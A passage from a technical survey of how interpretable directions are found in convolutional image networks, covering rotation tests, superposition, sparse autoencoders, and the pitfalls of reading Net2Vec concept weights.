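The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the number of detectors fell as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and ImageNet. Both networks lost detectors, and the Places network, which started with more, lost more.

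The rotation destroys no information, because the reverse rotation $Q^\top$ recovers the original activations exactly. If the rest of the network, $g$, is applied after reversing the rotation, its output $g(Q^\top\mathbf{r})$ from the rotated activations $\mathbf{r}$ is the same as before. To test whether a network could also learn from a rotated layer, Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers after the last pooling step. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it. A network can therefore classify equally well with axes that match far fewer concepts.

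Both early results can be true because they come from different measurements. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images with the strongest responses, while Network Dissection scores a mask over the whole dataset. Similar image patches produce similar activations, so they lie close together in activation space whichever axes are used. The few points farthest out along a random direction often come from the same cluster and look alike, even if the direction separates that cluster poorly from everything else. In Zhou and colleagues' example for "head", the strongest patches for the best rotated axis look highly consistent, but the axis has a lower IoU than the best filter.

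The 80% figure depends partly on the 0.04 threshold. An axis whose IoU falls from 0.05 to 0.03 stops counting as a detector, even though its match with the concept has only weakened. The comparison is with random directions, so it doesn't contradict Net2Vec, which learns its directions from labels. On Broden, learned directions tend to match concepts better than single filters, which tend to do better than random directions.

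Rotating a layer's activations $\mathbf{a}$ by a matrix $Q$ doesn't change how well the best concept vector can perform, provided that the vector uses the raw activations. For any weights $\mathbf{w}$ in the original layer, the weights $Q\mathbf{w}$ give the same sum in the rotated one, since $(Q\mathbf{w})\cdot(Q\mathbf{a})=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}$. Schwalbe's version of Net2Vec uses raw activations, but the original segmentation model applies a cutoff to each filter before summing, so it depends on the filter axes even though it learns directions between them.

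### Why ReLU favours the filter axes

The rotation test doesn't explain why concepts should line up with filters. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero separately for each filter.

Suppose two images give the values $(1,-1)$ and $(1,-3)$ before the ReLU. Afterwards both are $(1,0)$, so the rest of the network receives the same input for both. If the values are rotated by 45 degrees first, they become $(1.41,\,0)$ and $(2.83,\,-1.41)$, and the ReLU turns these into $(1.41,\,0)$ and $(2.83,\,0)$, which differ. The next layer's weights can't undo the rotation, because they would have to turn both points back into $(1,0)$. The second point is twice the first, so any weighted sum of its values is also twice as large.

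Godfrey and colleagues prove that an invertible linear change made before a ReLU can be undone by a linear change after it only if it reorders the filters and multiplies each by a positive number. Such changes keep the same set of axes, so the ReLU singles out the filter axes, which researchers call a privileged basis. Bau and colleagues avoided this restriction by rotating the activations in a way that the next stage could reverse.

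If this explanation is right, filters should lose their advantage in layers that have no ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet:

| Network | ReLU on the tested output? | Interpretable axes after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | yes | fewer |
| ResNet-50, modified | no | about the same |
| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network | no | more |

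The results fit the prediction, but both networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable axes before rotation, so a rotation could eliminate fewer of them. The proof also shows only that the filter axes differ from other directions, not that training will align a concept such as dog or wheel with one of them.

A further experiment suggests that training does so only in part. Godfrey and colleagues trained pairs of small networks from different random starting points, then joined the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. When a freely learned linear map connected the two halves, accuracy was nearly as high as in the original networks. When the connection could only reorder and rescale the filters, accuracy fell by less than about 10 percentage points at most layers. If both networks had learned the same filters in a different order, reordering and rescaling would have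 avoided any loss.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation reduces the number of detectors by making it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training. They did not test this directly. The hypothesis also needs further explanation for networks with ReLUs, because an arbitrary rotation changes what such a network computes.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, can lead the network to use directions between the axes even when the axes are privileged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks. A network with five features and two dimensions represented only the two most important features when features were often active together, but when features were rarely active, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

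Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with three colours in two dimensions. Red lies along $(1,\,0)$, green along $(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and blue along $(-0.5,\,-0.87)$. Each pair of directions is 120 degrees apart and has a dot product of $-0.5$. One reads out a colour by taking the dot product of the activations with that colour's direction and applying a ReLU.

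| Active colours | Activations | Red readout | Green readout | Blue readout | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | red 1 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | red 0.5, green 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

The unwanted values of $-0.5$ are interference. The ReLU removes them completely when only one colour is active. When two are active, the readout gives the right colours at half strength. When all three are fully active, they cancel out, so white produces the same activations as black. Some other mixtures are also indistinguishable. For example, a dark red with one third red and no green or blue produces the same activations, $(0.33,\,0)$, as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. Storing three colours in two dimensions works only if all three are rarely active at once.

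Features are easier to separate in this example than in a real convolutional layer, where activations after a ReLU cannot be negative. Three features that each produce non-negative activations would have to fit into a quarter of the plane, for instance along $(1,\,0)$, $(0.71,\,0.71)$ and $(0,\,1)$. If the two outer features are both active, the activations are $(1,\,1)$, and the middle feature has the highest readout of the three, 1.41, even though it is absent.

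More dimensions make superposition much cheaper. For $n$ directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any two, measured by the size of their dot product, is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

This gives 0.5 for three directions in two dimensions, as in the colour example, but only 0.055 for Broden's 1,197 concepts in conv5's 256 dimensions.

Recovery still depends on how many features are active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, with well-spread directions, one can identify every possible set of active features up to a size of order $\sqrt{d}$. If the active features are random, the limit rises to order $d/\log n$, with a small chance of failure. For conv5 and Broden, these expressions equal 16 and about 36, but they omit constant factors, so they give only the rough scale of the limits for AlexNet.

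A filter can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, points out that a network can have enough dimensions for all its features and still store them along directions that don't line up with its units. The rotated AlexNet layer is an example, since the rotation mixed concepts together without adding any.

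Learned directions can also mix concepts. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that the vector for "red" also encoded "not green" and "not blue". The network had more units than concepts, so a lack of space could not have caused the mixing. The paper attributes it to associations between the concepts and to a training process that pushes the vectors of mutually exclusive concepts apart.

### When one neuron can separate a concept

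Whether any direction can separate a concept perfectly depends on how the concept's examples are arranged. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves the exact conditions for a neuron that computes a weighted sum plus a constant and is active when the result is positive. The neuron's weights can take any value, so it corresponds to a whole concept vector with a bias. An existing filter's weights are fixed, which makes perfect separation harder.

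The conditions use the convex hull of a set of points, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Let $C$ be the examples of the concept and $D$ all the other examples. One neuron can separate them if and only if the two hulls do not meet:

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)}=\varnothing$$

Several neurons that must all be active together can separate them if and only if no other example lies in the concept's hull:

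$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{D}=\varnothing$$

The bar adds limit points and makes no difference for a finite set of images.

Suppose a layer has one filter, whose response is 1 for wolves, 2 for dogs and 3 for bears. A single neuron is active either above some cutoff or below it, so it cannot pick out dogs. Two neurons can, if one is active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5, because only dogs activate both. No such pair can pick out "wild animal", which covers wolves and bears, because the response for dogs lies between the other two. A rule that required at least one of two neurons to be active would work, but the theorem covers only rules that require all the neurons to be active.

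Net2Vec's weighted sum differs from requiring several neurons to be active together. A weighted sum of raw activations has one flat boundary no matter how many filters it includes, so it counts as one neuron in this theory. A concept that needs 50 filters in such a sum may still need only one direction.

Passing the first test on a small dataset means little. In 256 dimensions, a single flat boundary can split up to 257 points into any two groups, unless the points lie in a special arrangement. With 50 images, a direction could therefore separate "dog" from "not dog" perfectly even if the labels were random, and only a test on new images would show that the direction does not detect dogs. The theorems also establish only that suitable neurons exist, and training may not find them.

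Zhang and colleagues also show how combinations weaken the argument that a layer has too few filters for all the concepts. If each concept can use one neuron or a pair, 256 neurons offer $256+32{,}640=32{,}896$ choices, far more than Broden's 1,197 concepts. This is an upper bound, because many pairs may be active on the same images or never active together.

### Choosing a better rotation

A random rotation makes the axes less interpretable, but a well-chosen one might make them more interpretable than the filters. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas search for such a rotation without using labels in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023). They reason that a patch of a red car is not also sky, an aeroplane or white, so if the axes are interpretable, only a few should respond at any one position.

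The method starts from the filter axes and adjusts them, keeping them perpendicular. It measures how concentrated the responses at a position are by converting them into shares $q_i$ that add up to 1 and computing the entropy, $-\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i$. The entropy is 0 when one axis has the whole response and 2 when four axes share it equally. Training lowers the average entropy, and other loss terms make sure that some axis responds strongly at each position, that every axis is used somewhere, and that responses fall clearly on one side of the cutoff.

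Doumanoglou and colleagues then labelled the axes with Network Dissection and scored them on separate Broden images. When the IoU of every axis was added up, the new axes did much better than the filters in ResNet18 and VGG16. When each distinct concept was counted only once, at its best IoU, the new axes were clearly better in ResNet18 but only about equal in VGG16. Scores also improved in AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

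Some of this gain may come from the cutoffs rather than the rotation, since the original filters kept the 0.5% cutoff while the new axes had a learned one. The loss also needs careful balancing. Without the term that keeps every axis in use, the summed IoU fell well below that of the original filters in both networks tested.

Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared their axes with a supervised set of 660 directions, one for each labelled object or part. The supervised directions covered many more distinct concepts, but their total IoU was lower, perhaps because the unsupervised method can use several axes for one concept. That method had at most 512 axes, so each duplicate left fewer for other concepts.

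The average angle between supervised directions was 85.7 degrees in ResNet18 and 88.2 in VGG16. Doumanoglou and colleagues take this as support for making the axes perpendicular, but the support is weak because random directions in 512 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, averaging 90 degrees with a typical spread of about 2.5. Some pairs of supervised directions were much closer, as little as 45.5 degrees apart in ResNet18. Perpendicular axes cannot represent such pairs faithfully, and Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle positively correlated concepts, such as a car and its wheels.

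In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) choose a rotation based on how much each part contributes to the network's answer, and let a concept span several dimensions. For the class "basketball" in VGG16, four groups of dimensions corresponded to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

### Splitting one filter into several directions

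Another approach is to start from a polysemantic filter and look for the directions it mixes. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) take the 100 images that activate a filter most. For each image, they average each activation map in the layer to get a list of numbers. They group images with similar lists, remove outliers and average the lists within each group. Each average, scaled to length 1, is a concept vector.

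In a test on a late layer of Inception V3 with 2,048 filters, filter 35 responded to both apples and sports fields, and the method gave a separate vector for each. The images with the largest responses along each vector no longer mixed the two subjects. Filter 1 responded to underwater scenes, which split into divers and general scenes such as coral under a strict setting but stayed together under a looser one. The number of concepts found in a filter therefore depends partly on the setting the researcher chooses.

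Eight people judged concepts from the layer's first eight filters. They always found the one image that came from a different concept, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. This supports the claim that the groups are coherent, though only for their strongest images. O'Mahony and colleagues also report that the images were far more similar to their concept vector than to the filter's axis. This was almost inevitable, because the vector is an average of those same images, while the axis uses only one of the 2,048 activations. The test includes no segmentation score to show how much better the new vectors detect apples across a whole dataset.

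In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) split a unit according to the circuits that activate it. *DUNE* (2026) develops this idea by recording how much each unit in the previous layer contributes whenever the polysemantic unit responds. It scales each record to the same length, so that only the pattern of contributions matters, then groups similar patterns. If apples and sports fields reach a filter through different earlier units, they should fall into separate groups even if the filter responds to both equally strongly. Unlike PURE, DUNE doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance.

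### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for new directions across a whole layer and can find more of them than the layer has filters. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector $\mathbf{a}$ from a few directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ in a long list:

$$\mathbf{a}\approx\hat{\mathbf{a}}=\mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{d}_i,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert\mathbf{a}-\hat{\mathbf{a}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{a})$$

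The non-negative number $f_i$ measures how active feature $i$ is. The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. Training needs no concept labels, but someone has to name the features afterwards, which raises the same difficulties as naming filters.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as the layers had filters. Earlier researchers had found filters that detect curves at different orientations, with gaps between some of the orientations. Gorton tested the new features on artificial curves and found detectors for several of the missing orientations. A search through individual filters would have missed these detectors, because no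 filter responds most strongly at those orientations.

The autoencoder also split filters that had more than one meaning. One filter responded to curves in two very different orientations, and its main components were a detector for each orientation and a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this third feature was an error. With a larger $\lambda$, which makes the method favour sparsity more strongly, it became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. The split therefore depends on a setting the researcher chooses, so the trend doesn't settle whether the network represents the double curve as one feature or two.

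Gorton checked images across the full range of each feature's activity, but the study presents examples and gives no overall score comparing features with filters. In the two deepest of the five layers, its autoencoders covered only one of each layer's parallel branches. When Gorton later trained on all the branches of one layer together, even the feature most concentrated in the branch studied earlier had only about 80% of its positive weight there. The curve features were real, but training on one branch had hidden others that span several branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of features spread over more than one layer, which no set of axes within a single layer would capture fully.

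Zhang and colleagues measured how often a single autoencoder feature is enough to detect a concept. For each concept, they ranked the features by F1 score, which is the Dice coefficient applied to whole examples instead of pixels, and required the best few to be active together. The photographs came from ten ImageNet classes, and DINOv3, a recent image model, represented each photograph as 768 numbers.

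| Concept | One feature | Several features | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial cluster surrounded by others | 0.405 | 0.887 | 7 |
| Artificial cluster at the edge | 0.475 | 0.996 | 3 |
| Tench, a fish, in photographs | 0.446 | 0.768 | 5 |

The surrounded cluster behaves as the theory predicts, since one flat boundary cannot isolate it. The cluster at the edge needs only one boundary, and a differently tuned autoencoder separated it perfectly with one feature. Needing three features for the edge cluster is therefore a result of poor directions, not the shape of the concept. These scores compare features within an autoencoder, so they do not measure any gain over the original axes.

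The type of autoencoder also mattered. With a ReLU autoencoder, 13 of the 15 concepts (ten photograph classes and five ratings of written reviews) got their best score from several features. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the $k$ most active features for each example. When Zhang and colleagues compared both types, 12 of the 15 concepts got their best overall score from a single Top-K feature. A Top-K feature is active only when it ranks in the top $k$, so its boundary depends on other features as well as its own direction.

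Researchers use sparse autoencoders most in language models, where it is still unclear whether new axes are needed at all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the original neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers gave as sparse a description as autoencoder features did. This doesn't show that each neuron has one clear meaning, and those networks have no convolutional filters. But given this result, any claim that an autoencoder has found better units needs the original ones as a baseline.

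## What do the learned weights say about a concept?

Net2Vec gives every concept a list of weights, one per filter. Fong and Vedaldi use these lists for detection and also as embeddings, a term from language research for vectors that place words with similar uses close together. They argue that if "dog" and "cat" have similar weights, the network represents dogs and cats in similar ways. That conclusion depends on what a weight measures, and a filter can have a large weight for a concept without carrying any information about it.

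### Neighbouring concepts

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

It is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. The weights (2, 1) and (1, 2), for example, have a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8. These are the nearest neighbours of four concepts in AlexNet's conv5:

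| Concept | Neighbours, segmentation vectors | Neighbours, classification vectors |
|---|---|---|
| dog | cat 0.81, horse 0.73, muzzle 0.73, ear 0.72, tail 0.72 | muzzle 0.73, paw 0.65, tail 0.52, nose 0.47, torso 0.44 |
| wheel | bicycle 0.86, motorbike 0.66, carriage 0.54 | headlight 0.66, car 0.53, bicycle 0.52 |
| house | building 0.77, henhouse 0.62, balcony 0.56 | path 0.56, dacha 0.54, hovel 0.54 |
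| bedroom | (no labelled regions) | headboard 0.90, bed 0.85, pillow 0.84 |

Fong and Vedaldi conclude that segmentation weights group objects of the same kind, such as dogs, cats and horses, while classification weights group an object with its parts. The contrast is less clear than that, because three of the five segmentation neighbours of "dog" are also parts.

The training images explain much of the pattern. A segmentation vector for "dog" is trained only on pictures that contain dogs, so little in its training makes it differ from the vector for "cat". A classification vector has to separate whole pictures. Pictures with a labelled muzzle often also show a dog, so the two concepts have similar training labels and get similar weights. "Bedroom" and "headboard" have a cosine of 0.90, although a room and a piece of furniture look quite different.

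Fong and Vedaldi's supplement gives more examples of this sensitivity to context. When they clustered the vectors, "mountain" was grouped with "rock", "cliff" and "badlands" for segmentation, but with "water", "boat", "sea" and "sand" for classification. In a two-dimensional map of the classification vectors for the PASCAL VOC classes, birds were near aeroplanes, while sheep, cows and horses were apart from cats and dogs.

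### Adding and subtracting concepts

In word embeddings, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Fong and Vedaldi tried the same kind of arithmetic on the segmentation vectors of conv5, after scaling each to length 1.

| Sum | Closest concepts |
|---|---|
| grass + blue − green | sky 0.17, patio 0.10, greenhouse 0.10, purple 0.09, water 0.09 |
| grass − green | earth 0.22, path 0.21, brown 0.18, sand 0.16, patio 0.15 |
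| tree − wood | plant 0.36, flower 0.29, brush 0.29, bush 0.28, green 0.25 |
| person − torso | foot 0.12, hand 0.10, grass 0.09, mountain pass 0.09, backpack 0.09 |

A cosine of 0.17 is very low. Random directions in 256 dimensions typically have cosines within about $1/\sqrt{256}\approx 0.06$ of zero, and the closest of some 680 random vectors would usually reach about 0.2, though the comparison is rough because concept vectors are not spread evenly. The list also almost certainly leaves out the concepts that went into the sum, because if "grass", "blue" and "green" were perpendicular, the result would have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{3}\approx 0.58$ with "grass" itself.

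The best evidence for the arithmetic is therefore that "sky" ranked first among hundreds of candidates, rather than how close it was. Four examples without a success rate are weak evidence for a general rule, and "mountain pass" and "backpack" in the last row look like noise. "Plant" at 0.36 is clearly above chance, but "tree" may already have been close to "plant" before the subtraction.

### Comparing networks through their concepts

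The vectors for "dog" in two networks are not directly comparable, because filter 30 in one has nothing to do with filter 30 in the other, and the layers may differ in width. The cosine between "dog" and "cat" avoids this problem, since it is a single number in any network. Fong and Vedaldi compare two sets of vectors by adding up the squared differences between such cosines over all pairs of concepts:

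$$D_{1,2}=\sum_{c,\,c'}\big(\cos_1(c,c')-\cos_2(c,c')\big)^2$$

They did this for 501 concepts and 24 sets of vectors. Eleven networks each provided a segmentation set and a classification set, and the other two sets came from language. One used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. Each concept's vector had a 1 for every entry on its path through the hierarchy and a 0 for the rest. The other came from Word2Vec, which learns word vectors from text, in this case about 100 million characters of Wikipedia.

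The classification vectors were closer to both language sets than the segmentation vectors were. The vectors from two self-supervised AlexNets, one trained on tracking objects and the other on sound, differed considerably from most other sets. But $D$ also depends on how high the cosines are overall. If every pair of concepts had a cosine 0.2 higher in one set than in another, $D$ would be about 10,000, even though both sets ranked all the pairs identically. A smaller distance to WordNet therefore doesn't prove that a network groups concepts more as WordNet does.

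### Do the weights agree with the single-filter scores?

If a filter marks dogs well by itself, one would expect it to have a large positive weight for "dog". To check this, Fong and Vedaldi set the negative weights to zero and correlated the remaining values with the filters' set IoU for each of the 682 concepts. The table shows how often the correlation was significant at the 0.01 level. The last row follows from the number of filters, assuming a two-sided test.

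| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts with a significant correlation | 47% | 69% | 81% | 79% | 82% |
| Filters in the layer | 64 | 192 | 384 | 256 | 256 |
| Smallest significant correlation | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The two views of a layer are related for most concepts. Fong and Vedaldi describe the relation as often strong, but statistical significance alone doesn't show that it is. In conv5, a correlation of 0.16 is significant, although it explains less than 3% of the variation in the weights. The rise from 47% to 82% is also partly due to the number of filters, because weaker correlations reach significance in layers with more filters.

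Because of this result, Fong and Vedaldi suggest measuring a filter's contribution to a concept by its share of the total absolute weight, $|w_k|/\sum_j|w_j|$. This share includes negative weights, which the correlation left out.

### A large weight for a filter that carries only background

Imagine a layer in which filter 1 responds to both dogs and grass, and filter 2 responds only to grass. Their activations at four positions are:

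| Position | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 1 − filter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a floor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog in grass | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 4 | 4 | 0 |

No cutoff on filter 1 separates dogs from non-dogs, because the filter responds more to plain grass than to a dog on a floor. The weights (1, −1) separate them perfectly. Filter 2 has half of the total absolute weight, yet it contains no information about dogs, and its average activation is 2 with or without a dog. Its large negative weight subtracts the grass response from filter 1's activation.

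In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues describe the same situation in brain recordings, where one sensor picks up a signal of interest plus a heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat. They warn that a surgeon who relied on the weights could cut in the wrong place.

The sign of a weight does not identify such cases either. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, only channel 1 has an average that differs between the two conditions. The random fluctuations of the two channels tend to go in opposite directions, so adding channel 2 cancels some of the noise in channel 1. The best weights are both positive and in the ratio 1 to 2, with the larger weight on the uninformative channel 2. These weights serve their purpose, since using both channels raises the correlation with the true condition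 from 0.83 to 0.92.

Cancellation can also give unrelated concepts similar weight vectors. With an added filter that responds to cows and grass, the layer has three filters, in the order dog-and-grass, cow-and-grass, and grass. The weights (1, 0, −1) extract dogs, and (0, 1, −1) extract cows. Their cosine is 0.5, entirely because both vectors subtract grass. So a high cosine between two animals in Net2Vec could come partly from a background they share.

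### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish the weights that extract a signal from its activation pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single concept, one can calculate the pattern from the weights. Its value for filter $k$ is proportional to the covariance between that filter's activations and the weighted sum:

$$p_k \;\propto\; \mathrm{Cov}\Big(a_k,\;\sum_j w_j a_j\Big)$$

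In the four-position example, the weighted sum is 1, 1, 0, 0. Its covariance is 0.25 with filter 1 and 0 with filter 2, so the pattern is proportional to (1, 0) and correctly leaves out the grass filter. The weights and the pattern have the same direction only in special cases, such as when the filters are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Filters in a convolutional layer often respond to the same things, so there is little reason to expect the two directions to match.

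Haufe and colleagues measured the difference in simulations with 64 channels, in which they knew the true pattern. Each of 100 datasets mixed a weak signal with a much stronger disturbance and noise. They then correlated the estimates with the truth:

| Estimate | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Classifier weights, no penalty on large weights | 0.44 |
| Classifier weights, penalty that favours few non-zero weights | 0.65 |
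| Classifier weights, penalty on squared weights | 0.76 |
| Patterns calculated from any of these classifiers | 0.96–0.99 |

The weights also varied more from dataset to dataset than the patterns did. Penalties improved the weights but did not solve the problem, because a signal that appears in many channels can have weights on only a few. But a pattern is only as good as the signal that the weights extract, and it includes anything else that varies with that signal.

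Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to concept vectors in image networks in *Navigating Neural Space*. They predict each activation from the concept's label, rather than the label from the activations. If the label is binary, the resulting vector is the average activations of images with the concept minus the average for images without it, so it needs no classifier. The vector also handles rescaling sensibly. Multiplying a filter's activations by 1,000 multiplies its entry in the vector by 1,000, but divides its weight in an unpenalised classifier by 1,000.

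To test the vectors against a concept's true direction, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differed only in that concept. They stamped a time on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and exchanged body parts on computer-generated birds. They took the difference between the two sets of activations in a pair as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets, the pattern vectors had a higher cosine similarity with this direction than the classifier weights did. However, the classifier weights were better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

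This test favours the pattern somewhat, because both the pattern and the target are differences between activations with and without the concept. A practical task provides more independent evidence. Pahde and colleagues retrained networks that had learned to rely on irrelevant marks, using a penalty on sensitivity to the mark's direction. They then used an attribution method, which divides an output among the pixels responsible for it, to measure how much of the output still depended on the mark. These are the shares for VGG-16:

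| Direction used for the penalty | Timestamp | Band-aid |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Best of four types of classifier weights | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Pattern | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The advantage did not fully carry over to other networks. In ResNet-18, the share for timestamps fell only from 0.30 to 0.28. The pattern raised that network's accuracy on images with added timestamps from 0.54 to 0.73, compared with at most 0.60 for classifier weights. However, its accuracy on clean images fell from 0.84 to 0.76.

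Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier weights for deciding whether an image contains a concept. That is Net2Vec's original task, so its accuracy scores are unaffected. Problems arise when someone uses the same weights to identify which filters respond to a concept or which concepts are alike.

### Duplicate filters and repeated fits

Weights are also ambiguous when two filters respond alike. If filters 1 and 2 have identical activations, only the sum of their weights matters. The weights (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (5, −2) all add up to 3, so they produce exactly the same masks. But filter 2 would look irrelevant under the first pair, as important as filter 1 under the second, and like evidence against the concept under the third. The cosine similarity between the second and third pairs is only 0.39.

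Gradient descent does not determine how weight is divided between identical filters, because their weights get identical corrections at every step and the difference between them stays whatever it was at the start. A penalty on squared weights would favour an even split, but that split would reflect the penalty rather than the network. The activation pattern avoids the ambiguity, since identical filters have the same covariance with the sum. Exact duplicates are rare, but near-duplicates must be common in a layer such as the ResNet layer where 858 filters detect 75 object concepts.

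In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) measured how much concept vectors change when they are fitted again. They fitted each vector 15 times under different starting conditions, leaving the networks unchanged, and averaged the cosines between the results. They tested the concepts "legs", "head" and "torso" in three object detectors, and "stripes", "zigzags" and "dots" in three classifiers. The study compared vectors with one weight per filter, as in Net2Vec, with vectors that have a separate weight for every filter at every position.

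| Network | One weight per filter | One weight per filter and position |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, an object detector | 0.86–0.98 | 0.35–0.71 |
| SSD, an object detector | 0.92–0.97 | 0.24–0.84 |
| ResNet-50, a classifier | 0.87–0.97 | 0.62–0.75 |

The ranges cover the ten or seven layers tested in each network. Vectors with one weight per filter are fairly stable, though a cosine of 0.87 is still an angle of about 30 degrees. Vectors with many more weights vary much more, probably because the 80 training examples per concept are too few to determine them. More examples made the vectors more stable, and Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60.

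These results are encouraging for Net2Vec, but they do not cover its original segmentation loss, where whether training works can depend on the starting weights. A stable vector can also be a poor one. Mikriukov and colleagues tested vectors with one weight per position, shared by all filters, and in the last ResNet-50 layer these had a cosine of 0.98 between fits. The average F1 score of these vectors for telling the concepts apart was only 0.42, compared with 0.96 for vectors with one weight per filter. Likewise, a fitting method that always subtracts grass in the same way will produce consistently misleading weights.

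### Does the vector depend on the background?

In the grass example, the background was equally common with and without a dog, but real photographs are less balanced. Sheep usually stand in fields, so a vector for "sheep" may work well only there. Schwalbe and colleagues (2025) tested this by cutting labelled objects out of photographs and placing them on new backgrounds. They used 20 concepts from PASCAL VOC, 50 from a part of ImageNet with labelled regions, and seven networks, including two transformers, which are not convolutional.

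They replaced backgrounds with a photograph of a place, a patchwork of pieces from such photographs, or a scene from an image generator. For the main test, they trained Net2Vec vectors on the original photographs and measured the IoU of the resulting masks on objects pasted into ten kinds of place. For four concepts, the table shows how much the average IoU differed from that concept's average on arbitrary new backgrounds. The changes are relative, so a drop of 20% from an IoU of 0.45 leaves 0.36.

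| Concept | Indoors | Field | Road | Machinery | Original photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +8.4% | −1.9% | +2.1% | −0.3% | +10.6% |
| Cow | −19.1% | +8.8% | +0.2% | −17.9% | +14.7% |
| Train | −22.8% | +14.8% | −4.9% | −32.5% | +12.2% |
| Bottle | −9.6% | +8.8% | −8.2% | −29.6% | −18.1% |

Some of these effects have little to do with what the vector learned about typical surroundings. Engine rooms are full of detail and make almost every object harder to outline, while open fields make most objects easier. Even bottles are easier to outline in a field than indoors, where people usually keep them. Differences between concepts are better evidence that the vectors depend on familiar settings. For example, an indoor background makes cats easier to outline and cows harder.

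Schwalbe and colleagues suggest that the vectors use the background as extra evidence for the object. Alternatively, the "cow" vector may mark parts of a living room by mistake, because its training pictures contained a lot of grass to reject but little furniture. Either way the IoU falls, so the score alone doesn't show whether the vector missed a cow or wrongly marked a sofa.

Road backgrounds had very small effects on Net2Vec's IoU for animals, although the study emphasises the danger of failing to recognise animals on roads. The IoU changed by −0.9% for red foxes, −2.2% for elephants and +0.7% for wild boar. It dropped more for objects such as boats (−10.9%) and street signs (−9.7%).

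Schwalbe and colleagues then trained new vectors on pictures with replaced backgrounds. These vectors did better on objects in new settings and little or no worse on the original photographs. They report the improvement in charts, without giving numbers. One new background per training picture was enough, since using 4, 8 or 32 did not raise the average IoU. The patchwork backgrounds did not clearly work better than simple photographs. The new vectors also pointed in noticeably different directions from the old ones, so a concept's nearest neighbours may depend on the backgrounds in the training pictures.

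If a weakness disappears after such training, the original photographs probably caused it. Schwalbe and colleagues take any remaining weakness as a possible sign of bias in the network itself, but it could also mean that some backgrounds are harder.

### Concepts that occur together

Replacing the background does not help when two concepts belong to the same object or person. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, beards and neckties often appear together because both are more common among men. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* that the vectors for such attributes point in similar directions. They used the pattern vectors of Pahde and colleagues, which are particularly prone to this problem.

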